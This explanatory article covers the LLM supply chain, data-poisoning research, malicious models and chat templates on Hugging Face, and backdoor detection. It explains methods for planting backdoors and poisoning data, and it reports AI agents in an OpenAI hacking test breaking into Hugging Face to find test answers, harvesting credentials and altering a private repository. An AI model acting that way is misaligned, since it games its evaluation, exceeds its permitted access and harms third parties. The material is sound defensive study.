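# Security of the large language model supply chain and the data flowing into and out of it

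## What is the supply chain of a language model, and where can it be attacked?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To train a model, a developer feeds it very large quantities of text, and a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, the *weights*, until the predictions improve. Most of the text comes from people the developer has never met. The *supply chain* of a language model is all the outside data, models, software and services used to build and run it, from the training text and software libraries to the documents the model uses when it answers. An attacker who tampers with any of these may be able to change what the model does, and private information can leak through many of them.

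### Building and deploying a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into six stages. Developers first collect text, remove duplicates and try to filter out harmful or private material. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, then uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller dataset to specialise it or shape its behaviour. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

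In the fourth stage, developers combine the model with other components to build a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Many systems use *retrieval*, which means they fetch outside documents when the user asks a question and give them to the model along with the *prompt*, the text the user typed. Some also have *plug-ins*, third-party software that lets a model read outside data or take actions, such as sending an email.

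The system then goes into use. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access, while others publish them on a *model hub*, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. The last stage is monitoring the system and updating it, often through more fine-tuning.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an idea of how many outsiders contribute to a model. Anthropic trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources that included Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed and other private collections, pages gathered by Anthropic's own crawler, printed texts, and text written by other models. The training data also included chats and coding sessions from users who had sent feedback or otherwise allowed their use. For a later model, Claude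 Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it used crowd workers from outside platforms to choose between answers and test the model's safety.

### The Dagstuhl map

*Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Dietrich and colleagues, 2024) examines how an adversary could attack a language model, with ChatGPT as the concrete example. It doesn't cover the use of such models to write malware. The paper grew out of a working group on language model security at Dagstuhl Seminar 23431, a week-long meeting on network attacks and AI held in Germany in October 2023. The group's first account appeared in the seminar's report, *Network Attack Detection and Defense*, edited by Dietrich, Kargl and colleagues, and the revised version was posted in December 2024.

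The group worried about the supply chain partly because pretraining needs so much text that developers fall back on public data, which anyone can add to. Attackers can also read most of that data, and can therefore look for subjects with so little text that a few planted documents would have a large influence. Pretraining is also too expensive for most organisations, which instead fine-tune somebody else's model, sometimes one that has already been fine-tuned several times. Security people call the record of where a model originated, what data each round of fine-tuning used and who provided that data its *provenance*. The group thought that without this record, an organisation would struggle to find the weaknesses in the model it deploys.

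The map has seven parts. The *model* is in the middle, and an organisation either uses it unchanged or fine-tunes it for a purpose. *Training data* are the large, mixed collections used for pretraining. *Human feedback* consists of labels, correct responses or rankings of the model's answers. *Fine-tuning data* are smaller, specific to a task or field such as finance, and may be of better quality. The *user* sends prompts, reads the answers and tries again. *User feedback data*, meaning prompts, conversations and ratings, may flow back into the model when its provider updates it. *External data* are the knowledge bases and search results that a system retrieves. The 2023 version of the map doesn't include external data, which suggests that retrieval became common quickly.

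The group also complained that OpenAI had declined to publish how it built the dataset for GPT-4. European law has since required limited disclosure about training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its template for public summaries covers public and private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is one such summary. Compliance seems patchy, judging by the title of *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review by AIAL, an accountability research group in Dublin. A summary that gives sizes in broad bands and names a handful of sources shows which channels exist, but nobody could use it to trace a suspicious document.

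### Permanent and ephemeral attacks

Debar and colleagues sort attacks by whether they change the model. A training-time attack alters the weights, and its effect is *permanent* because every later user gets the altered model. An inference-time attack targets the model in use, and its effect is *ephemeral* because it changes the output during a user's session without changing the weights.

*Data poisoning* is the clearest case of the permanent kind. An attacker places chosen material in the training or fine-tuning data to change the trained model's behaviour. The result may be a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In an example the group takes from earlier research, the trigger is the name "Joe Biden". When the name appears in the input, a poisoned model may wrongly classify a text as positive or produce a degenerate output, such as a single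 character. *Feedback poisoning* has a similar effect but works through the ratings of hired labellers or through users' conversations.

*Prompting attacks* manipulate the prompt to draw out a response that the model's developer meant to prevent. Their effects are temporary unless the provider trains on the conversation, which lets the attacker's text influence the model's weights. The privacy setting that controls training therefore also determines how long an attack can last. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT learns from people's conversations unless they opt out. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business, education and API customers, according to its help page *What if I want to keep my history on*.

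The group covers the remaining two classes in less detail. Under *algorithm poisoning*, it discusses the transformer, the network design these models use, but describes no attack on it. *Attacks on creating derivative products* manipulate the output, either directly by rewording an answer or indirectly with a tool that steers the model. The group's example is SVEN, a method that can make a model write either secure or risky code.

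The weakest point of the scheme is that none of its five classes covers the external data that the group added to its map in 2024. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds the missing class, *prompt injection*, which causes a model to treat an attacker's content as instructions. In the indirect form, the instructions are in a web page, document or email that the system later passes to the model. Such a document changes no weights, so its effect is ephemeral by the group's definition, but it can mislead one user after another until someone removes it from the system's library. Saved "memories" that a chatbot carries from one conversation to the next pose the same problem. The group's division still shows whether an attack changes the weights, but when a system stores data outside the model, it is no longer a guide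 to how long an attack will last.

What would an attacker want? The group lists six objectives:

- stealing the model, which saves the cost of training one;
- denial of service, for instance through inputs on which the model fails;
- making the model disclose private data;
- systematic bias in all its answers;
- gradual degeneration of its quality, perhaps through feedback;
- falsified output, an answer of the attacker's choosing to specific queries.

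The group was cautious about falsified output. Biased answers were an established problem, but nobody had yet demonstrated complete control of a model's output. To illustrate the risk, the group cited the malicious compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984, which plants a backdoor in the software it builds. A poisoned model that writes code could do the same, with far more varied backdoors than one compiler could produce.

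### An invented example: the hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant for its doctors. It downloads a model from a hub and fine-tunes it on its own clinical notes. It connects the model to a library of treatment guidelines maintained by an outside publisher, and to a plug-in that reads laboratory results and orders tests. Doctors rate the model's answers, and the hospital saves the conversations for the next round of fine-tuning. Later it gives a copy of the adapted model to a partner clinic. These are all ordinary connections.

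| Flow | Direction | Part of the Dagstuhl map | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | In | Model, with its maker's training data and human feedback behind it | A backdoor stays for as long as the hospital uses the weights |
| Model files and the software that loads them | In | None | Malicious code runs on the hospital's computers |
| Clinical notes | In | Fine-tuning data | Tampered notes change the weights; private details lodge in them |
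| Doctors' questions | In | User | A manipulated prompt distorts one session |
| Guideline passages | In | External data | Hidden instructions act whenever the system retrieves the passage |
| Laboratory results | In | None (plug-in) | False or booby-trapped results mislead the model |
| Answers | Out | User | The model repeats part of another patient's note |
| Searches of the guideline library | Out | External data | The publisher receives details of a patient |
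| Test orders and other requests | Out | None (plug-in) | Data reach the plug-in's maker; the model orders the wrong thing |
| Ratings and saved conversations | Out to storage, then back in | User feedback data | The store leaks; a bad entry becomes permanent at the next fine-tuning |
| Copy for the partner clinic | Out | Model | Patients' details travel inside the weights |

Several of the outflows depend on *memorisation*, in which a model stores training text in its weights and can later reproduce it. For confidentiality purposes, the weights of the hospital's fine-tuned model may therefore count as a copy of some of the notes it was trained on.

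The table also shows why inflows and outflows should be mapped together. An attacker could add a sentence to a guideline telling the assistant to include the patient's full record in its next request to the plug-in. The sentence would enter through the library, and the record would leave through the plug-in. A security officer who checked only the weights would miss the attack because it doesn't change them.

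### What lies off the map

Three rows of the table, which involve the hub's files and the plug-in, have no place on the group's map. Part of the reason is that the group treats ChatGPT as a pretrained model, when it is a system in the sense of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This leaves out the software around the weights. Debar and colleagues considered software but set it aside because they reasoned that language models run on code and all code has bugs, so attacks on the implementation are a familiar problem of traditional software and not a new attack objective.

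Leaving out conventional software attacks is reasonable in a paper about what is peculiar to language models, but a map of the supply chain should include them, because a conventional intrusion that arrives in a new kind of file harms the hospital just as much. Later maps include software. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (July 2025) lists four core components: libraries, datasets, models and applications. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe eight stages, with separate ones for packaging, for retrieval and memory, and for tools.

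Government agencies define the supply chain more broadly still. Australia and seven partner countries jointly issued the guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. It adds hardware, third-party services, and file formats, because some formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the model. In one of its cases, from 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency.

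Synthetic data are another gap. When a developer trains a model on text that an older model generated, the new model's supply chain includes the older model and that model's own supply chain.

### The questions the group left open

Debar and colleagues ended with questions about attack, defence and damage. They judged that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks and done little work on mitigation, and that a supply chain this extensive was very unlikely to avoid compromise entirely. There is now evidence on several of their questions.

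It is unclear how much poisoned data, or time, an attack needs. The group expected poison to remain a small share of any web-scale corpus, too small to ruin a model in general but enough for an attack on a narrow subject. But the share may not be the right measure. If an attacker needs a certain number of documents whatever the size of the corpus, a bigger corpus offers little protection. The group also asked whether attacks scale to very large models like those behind ChatGPT or work only on "toy problems".

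On defence, the group asked whether anyone can detect a backdoor, and how fast. It was pessimistic for a reason that better tools may not remove. People want a model that can learn any task, and a backdoor, the group suggested, "may be just yet another task". A defender would then be looking for one unwanted skill among thousands of wanted ones, without knowing what triggers it. The group also raised the possibility of repairing a model without retraining it from scratch, by making it unlearn the damage. The owner would need to know how far the damage extends and have data known to be clean, and both conditions are hard to meet.

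Assessing the damage is difficult because an attack may barely change the average score over all users. Different groups of people phrase their prompts differently, so an attacker could choose a trigger based on the grammar, style or keywords of one group and harm only that group.

The list has no question about how much private data a model discloses, although disclosure is among the six objectives. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, describes a follow-up seminar in November 2025 (25461) whose three themes were privacy, security and the wider effects on society. Its six working groups covered certification, the manipulation of people, privacy risks, peer review, the attack surface of whole systems, and benchmarks. The privacy group found that the boundaries between stored data, model memory and ephemeral use were increasingly blurred.

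## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a model?

To poison a model, an attacker has to get enough text into its training set to change what the model learns. For years, researchers mostly assumed that attackers could add data and studied the consequences. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get altered data into a large dataset, both of which exploit how people share data.

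### Getting data into the training set

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption or label for each, because copying the files would cost too much or raise copyright or privacy problems. Anyone who wants the data downloads the files from the original sites, perhaps years after the curator reviewed them. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys them can put different files at the old addresses. This is called *split-view* poisoning because the person training the model gets different data from what the curator saw. Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60.

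To see whether anyone still downloaded such lists, they bought a few expired domains from each dataset they studied, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen image 60% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already tried this and found none.

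The second weakness, *frontrunning*, matters more for language models because it affects Wikipedia, which many of them train on. Moderators usually undo vandalism there within minutes. But developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made on a published schedule and in a fixed order at the time of the study. Someone who edited an article just before it was copied could get the edit into the copy, where it would stay after moderators removed it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. Across the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the maximum 25.3%. These figures ignore account bans and limits on how fast people can edit, so a real attacker would have poisoned fewer articles.

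The proposed defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. The curator publishes a hash for every file, and the downloader discards any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted this defence. It stops the attack but also discards a lot of good data, because websites often resize and re-encode their images. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more of the data, but an attacker can craft a different image that matches. Hashes also can't detect files that were already poisoned when the curator hashed them.

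Defences against frontrunning aim to make the timing of an edit useless to the attacker. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which Carlini and colleagues estimated would protect 89.5% of them. Or it could hold each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Neither defence helps much with articles that few people watch, or with edits that look reasonable to a human reader. These defences also don't carry over to a general crawl such as Common Crawl, because most of the web has no moderators and no agreed original to check against.

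### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier pretraining experiments measured poisoned data as a percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%. That made large models look fairly safe, because developers train bigger models on more text, and 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, a lot for an outsider to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage was the right measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

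They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, though some of the smaller models got half or double that. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus and repeated every combination three times. The poisoned documents taught the models a simple backdoor, which makes them produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears.

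They measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

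A likely reason clean text doesn't dilute the poison is that it never contains the trigger phrase. However much clean text is added, the model learns nothing from it about how to respond to the phrase, so it doesn't counteract what the model learns from the 250 poisoned documents. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

The pattern held for a second backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the language-switching backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set had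 1,000 examples or 100,000 in total. For a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its clinical notes, this suggests that a few dozen tampered notes could affect the model however large the archive is.

The near-constant number of poisoned examples still varies with how the model is trained. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, an attack needed 20 to 90 poisoned ones to pass 80% success, depending on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights. Poison mixed evenly through the fine-tuning data worked best, and poison placed at the start mostly failed.

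Backdoors also faded when training continued on clean data. The language-switching backdoor weakened slowly under further pretraining, and the rate depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Brief corrective training on German questions with English answers removed nearly all of the backdoor from the 6.9-billion-weight model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the researchers knew what the unwanted behaviour was and trained directly against it, which a real defender usually couldn't do.

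The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to teach and measure. An attacker would rarely want it except to make a model useless on some subject. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as when and how to leak data. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than today's frontier models. The trend gives no reason to think their size protects them, but applying it to them is still an extrapolation.

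### From a comment section to the corpus

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data. Most text on the open web never reaches the training data, because developers discard a large part of what they crawl. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poisoned text would get through if an attacker posted it in public comments, which an attacker can do without owning or hacking the site.

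They multiplied three probabilities. The first is the chance that a page has a comment section at all. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% did. The second is the chance that a comment survives when software strips a page down to plain text. To measure it without touching real websites, they replaced comments in stored copies of pages with their own, and 71.9% came through. The last is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. They used the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus, which check for odd formatting, for English and for quality. About 5.5% of the pages passed all three. So:

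0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. To end up with 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. The attacker would need to post only about 6,000 comments, which spam software could easily do.

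The estimate could be too high or too low. In a larger count by the same researchers, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, which would lower the figure. Spam filters that aren't visible in a stored page would lower it further. Commercial laboratories use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. How the text gets onto a page also matters. Online advertisements let outsiders put content on other people's pages too, but they were useless for poisoning because their text never reaches the crawler's output.

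### Why 250 and 190,000 don't simply combine

Together, the two studies do not establish that 190,000 attempts would backdoor a model, partly because their documents differed in length. The poisoned documents in the first study averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments in the second averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. 250 comments would therefore contain far fewer tokens than 250 of the poisoned documents.

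Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues put several kinds of poison through such a rewrite. Gibberish of the kind used to plant a backdoor survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims favouring one company over its rival, written in normal English, survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes almost all of the gibberish, which has a known threshold of 250 documents, but keeps most of the favourable claims, which have no known threshold.

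To see what such claims do to a model, they trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one name in a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to the statement that favoured the attacker's choice. Clean models did so a little over half the time. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned. The last column shows how much of the increase remained after *instruction tuning*, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests.

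| Model size (weights) | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining left about the same bias in models of every size, but instruction tuning removed more of it from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

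The lower doses in the same experiment suggest that the number of poisoned tokens may matter for false claims as well. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points before instruction tuning. About 280,000 moved the 709-million-weight model by 11.1 points, although they made up only a tenth as large a share of its training text. This is only one comparison, and the study wasn't designed to test whether the number matters.

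### Does the poison survive when the model becomes an agent?

Not all poison follows the reassuring trend in the table. In a more recent paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an *agent*, a system that takes actions, in this case by running commands on a computer. All the later training used clean data. When the trigger appeared, the backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

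The backdoor survived and was stronger in the larger models. With a trigger that could occur naturally among a victim's files, the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string that an attacker would have to plant, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command and did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks, so a normal performance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

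The dose was about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the dose in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller doses, and the largest model still showed some effect when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens that sufficed for gibberish. This result partly answers the objection that small doses can only teach trivial behaviour, though the attack worked only occasionally at that dose.

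Later training weakened one kind of poison in larger models but not the other. The models and measurements differed, and counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts favours the attacker, but the type of poison probably matters too. A general preference for Boeing affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning reshapes. A backdoor's trigger never appears in clean training, so nothing corrects the backdoor. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models also retain rare associations better. This can't be the whole explanation, since the backdoor in Llama did fade after training on unrelated clean examples. For now, a developer can't count on routine fine-tuning to clean up a poisoned model.

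### General damage depends on the share

An attacker might also want to make a model worse at everything. Here the percentage does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion weights on text containing different shares of poison, and compared each with a clean twin. They ignored whether the trigger worked and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed an approximate power law:

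Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here Δ is the increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Cutting ε to a tenth cuts Δ to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, where its error is lowest. A small share of poison pushes the weights away from the bottom by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the error rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the error changes smoothly with the amount of poison. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and shifted with model size and training length. They suggest that training stops before the model reaches the bottom in the directions where it learns slowest. They could solve this exactly only in a much simpler model, and its link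 to real language models remains a hypothesis.

Their poison also contained a trigger, and one version of it produced gibberish, so the contrast with the 250-document result comes mainly from what each study measured. Training on clean documents moves the weights back towards good predictions on clean text, so performance there depends on the balance between clean and poisoned documents. The model learns its response to the trigger only from the poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 250 documents and the developer then makes the corpus 20 times larger, the general damage falls to a twentieth, assuming an exponent of 1 and everything else equal, while the backdoor works as well as before. Both results fit the Dagstuhl group's guess that poison in a web-scale corpus would be too diluted to ruin a model but enough for a narrow attack.

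However, the power law shouldn't be extrapolated to 250 poisoned documents. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small shares.

### Poisoning through feedback

Ratings give an attacker much less control over training than documents do, because a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down can only judge what the model has written. Providers have therefore tended to regard such feedback as low-risk. They also assumed that honest users would outnumber malicious ones, and that training on preferences mostly changes a model's tone rather than its knowledge.

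*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) challenged these assumptions by simulating an attack on two open models of about 7 billion weights. The attacker was a single user with no special access, who could only type prompts and vote on the answers. A few hundred such interactions were enough to make a model assert invented facts, repeat false financial news and write insecure code. The false facts also appeared in answers to questions quite unlike the attacker's prompts. Two methods of training on feedback were vulnerable.

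They first measured how far feedback training could change a model's knowledge if the attacker had direct access to the data. Poisoned examples made up 10% of a set of 2,000. After training, the model chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. These results are an upper limit on what an ordinary user could achieve, because that user has to get the model to produce the false statement before voting for it.

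The 10% figure is the weak point, because no single user supplies a tenth of the votes on a popular chatbot, and a provider can filter feedback or limit how much each account contributes. But if feedback behaves like the fine-tuning data in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 200 bad votes might be enough however many honest ones there are. Testing this would require keeping the number of bad votes fixed and adding honest ones until the effect disappeared.

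## Can a downloaded model or dataset be checked before use?

A downloaded model or dataset can be partly checked before use. A model can do harm in three unrelated ways: its files may contain a program that attacks the computer, its weights may contain a backdoor, or it may come from someone other than the publisher named on its label. Scanners can catch much of the hostile code, but no existing test can show that a large language model's weights are free of backdoors. Proof of origin is technically simple, but few publishers supply enough of it, and it covers less than people tend to assume.

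### Hostile code in the files

Model weights are only numbers, but loading them can run harmful code if the file format allows it. PyTorch, a widely used software library for building models, traditionally saved weights with *pickle*, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object. These run when the model is loaded and can call other functions on the computer, including ones that steal or delete files.

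The *safetensors* format removes this risk by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of their size and position. The loader also rejects a file unless the declared arrays fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program to the end.

A repository on a model hub usually holds more than weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which runs if the user switches on an option called "trust remote code". Leaving the option off has not always stopped such code from running. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws that Zafran Security found in a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code at one moment and loaded it at another, so a repository could pass the check and still run code. One attack required the attacker to swap a file within about 0.3 seconds. Hugging Face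 fixed the flaws in May 2026.

In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an attack that used several of these routes at once. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's report, an AI agent uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model containing a program that steals passwords and keys. The agent tested the program on its own machine and so published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second fake, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The hub disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no real victim.

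### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A safe weight format such as safetensors doesn't protect against a malicious *chat template*, which comes with the model in a separate file. The template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It runs before every reply and can add text that the user never sees in the chat window. Anyone who can edit the template can therefore give the model instructions for every reply without changing the weights. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instructions come with the model.

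Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported real attacks of this kind. Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a format that keeps the weights and the template in one file for running models on one's own computer.

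Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file contained a Windows *trojan*, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The trojan was stored after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack the trojan and start it. Loading the model did nothing harmful by itself, because the trojan would start only if the user ran the command.

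In the other three models, when the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. Whether this worked depended on whether the model followed the instruction and what the agent had permission to do. Nobody knows what the script did, because Düzgün could not recover a copy.

The Mir2k files also show how a check can go out of date. The account uploaded them with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and swapped in malicious ones on the 26th, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) by KIberblick, a German website on AI. Someone who read the template on the 25th would have found nothing wrong, although the trojan was already in the file. KIberblick recommends recording the exact version that passed the check and distributing only that one. It also warns against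 relying on the hub's virus scan, which covers only files under 2 GB, because many language models are larger.

All five models were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled them all, but KIberblick found an identical copy of one on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove the copies people already have.

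Five in 3.27 million is only limited reassurance, because the count covers one hub on one day. JFrog's 13 repositories had disappeared two days earlier. The program could also be hidden only in GGUF files, which 226,310 of the repositories contained, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title overstates the evidence, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected.

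*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts from a much larger count of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a commercial scanning database had flagged by January 2026. The database flags models for unsafe file formats and suspicious operations, so a flag doesn't prove an attack. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is one of Hugging Face's own test models.

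### The July 2026 intrusion through a dataset

A dataset can also be used to attack a computer, through the program that opens it. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically for purposes such as showing visitors the first few rows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability exploited this processing to break into Hugging Face. They had inferred that it might host the answers to their test.

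The agents published a dataset in a file format that allowed it to refer to data stored elsewhere. When Hugging Face's server followed the reference, it opened its own local files and returned the contents, including passwords for the production system. The agents then put an expression in a dataset's configuration, and the server executed it as code, which let them run commands inside Hugging Face's network.

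In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached a release.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. Hugging Face also verified that its published software packages were clean. It published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected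 with the test. The intruders also read some operational records of search queries.

The agents therefore stole data from the supply chain but, as far as anyone has found, did not poison it. They wanted test answers, whereas an intruder who wanted to spread a backdoor would have looked for a way to alter popular models. That intruder might not have needed to break into the servers, because anyone with the credentials for an account that has write access can upload files under its owner's name. According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub.

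Inspecting a dataset can itself be dangerous, so an organisation such as the hospital in the earlier example should open unfamiliar data on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. Even then, it would learn only whether the files are safe to open. A code scanner would not detect a few hundred poisoned documents in normal English, because they contain no code.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

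The buyer of a model usually has the weights but not the training data, and doesn't know what trigger to look for. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, launched the TrojAI programme in 2019 to build detectors for this situation. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick, takes little compute, and works best on small models when the analyst has other models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

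*Trigger inversion* runs the model and searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. With an image classifier, for example, the detector gradually alters a small patch of the picture until the model gives the same wrong label to every image. If a very small patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

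Text makes the search much harder. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, but it can't move slightly from one word towards another. The number of possible triggers is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of five-token sequences is:

100,000^5 = 10^25

The trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. Their programme was set up to develop such methods, and their conclusion supports the Dagstuhl group's pessimism about detection.

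A detector can also find a trigger that nobody planted. Models learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" in much the same way as planted ones. The difference hardly matters to a buyer who only wants to know whether the model is safe, but finding a trigger isn't enough to show that the supplier sabotaged the model.

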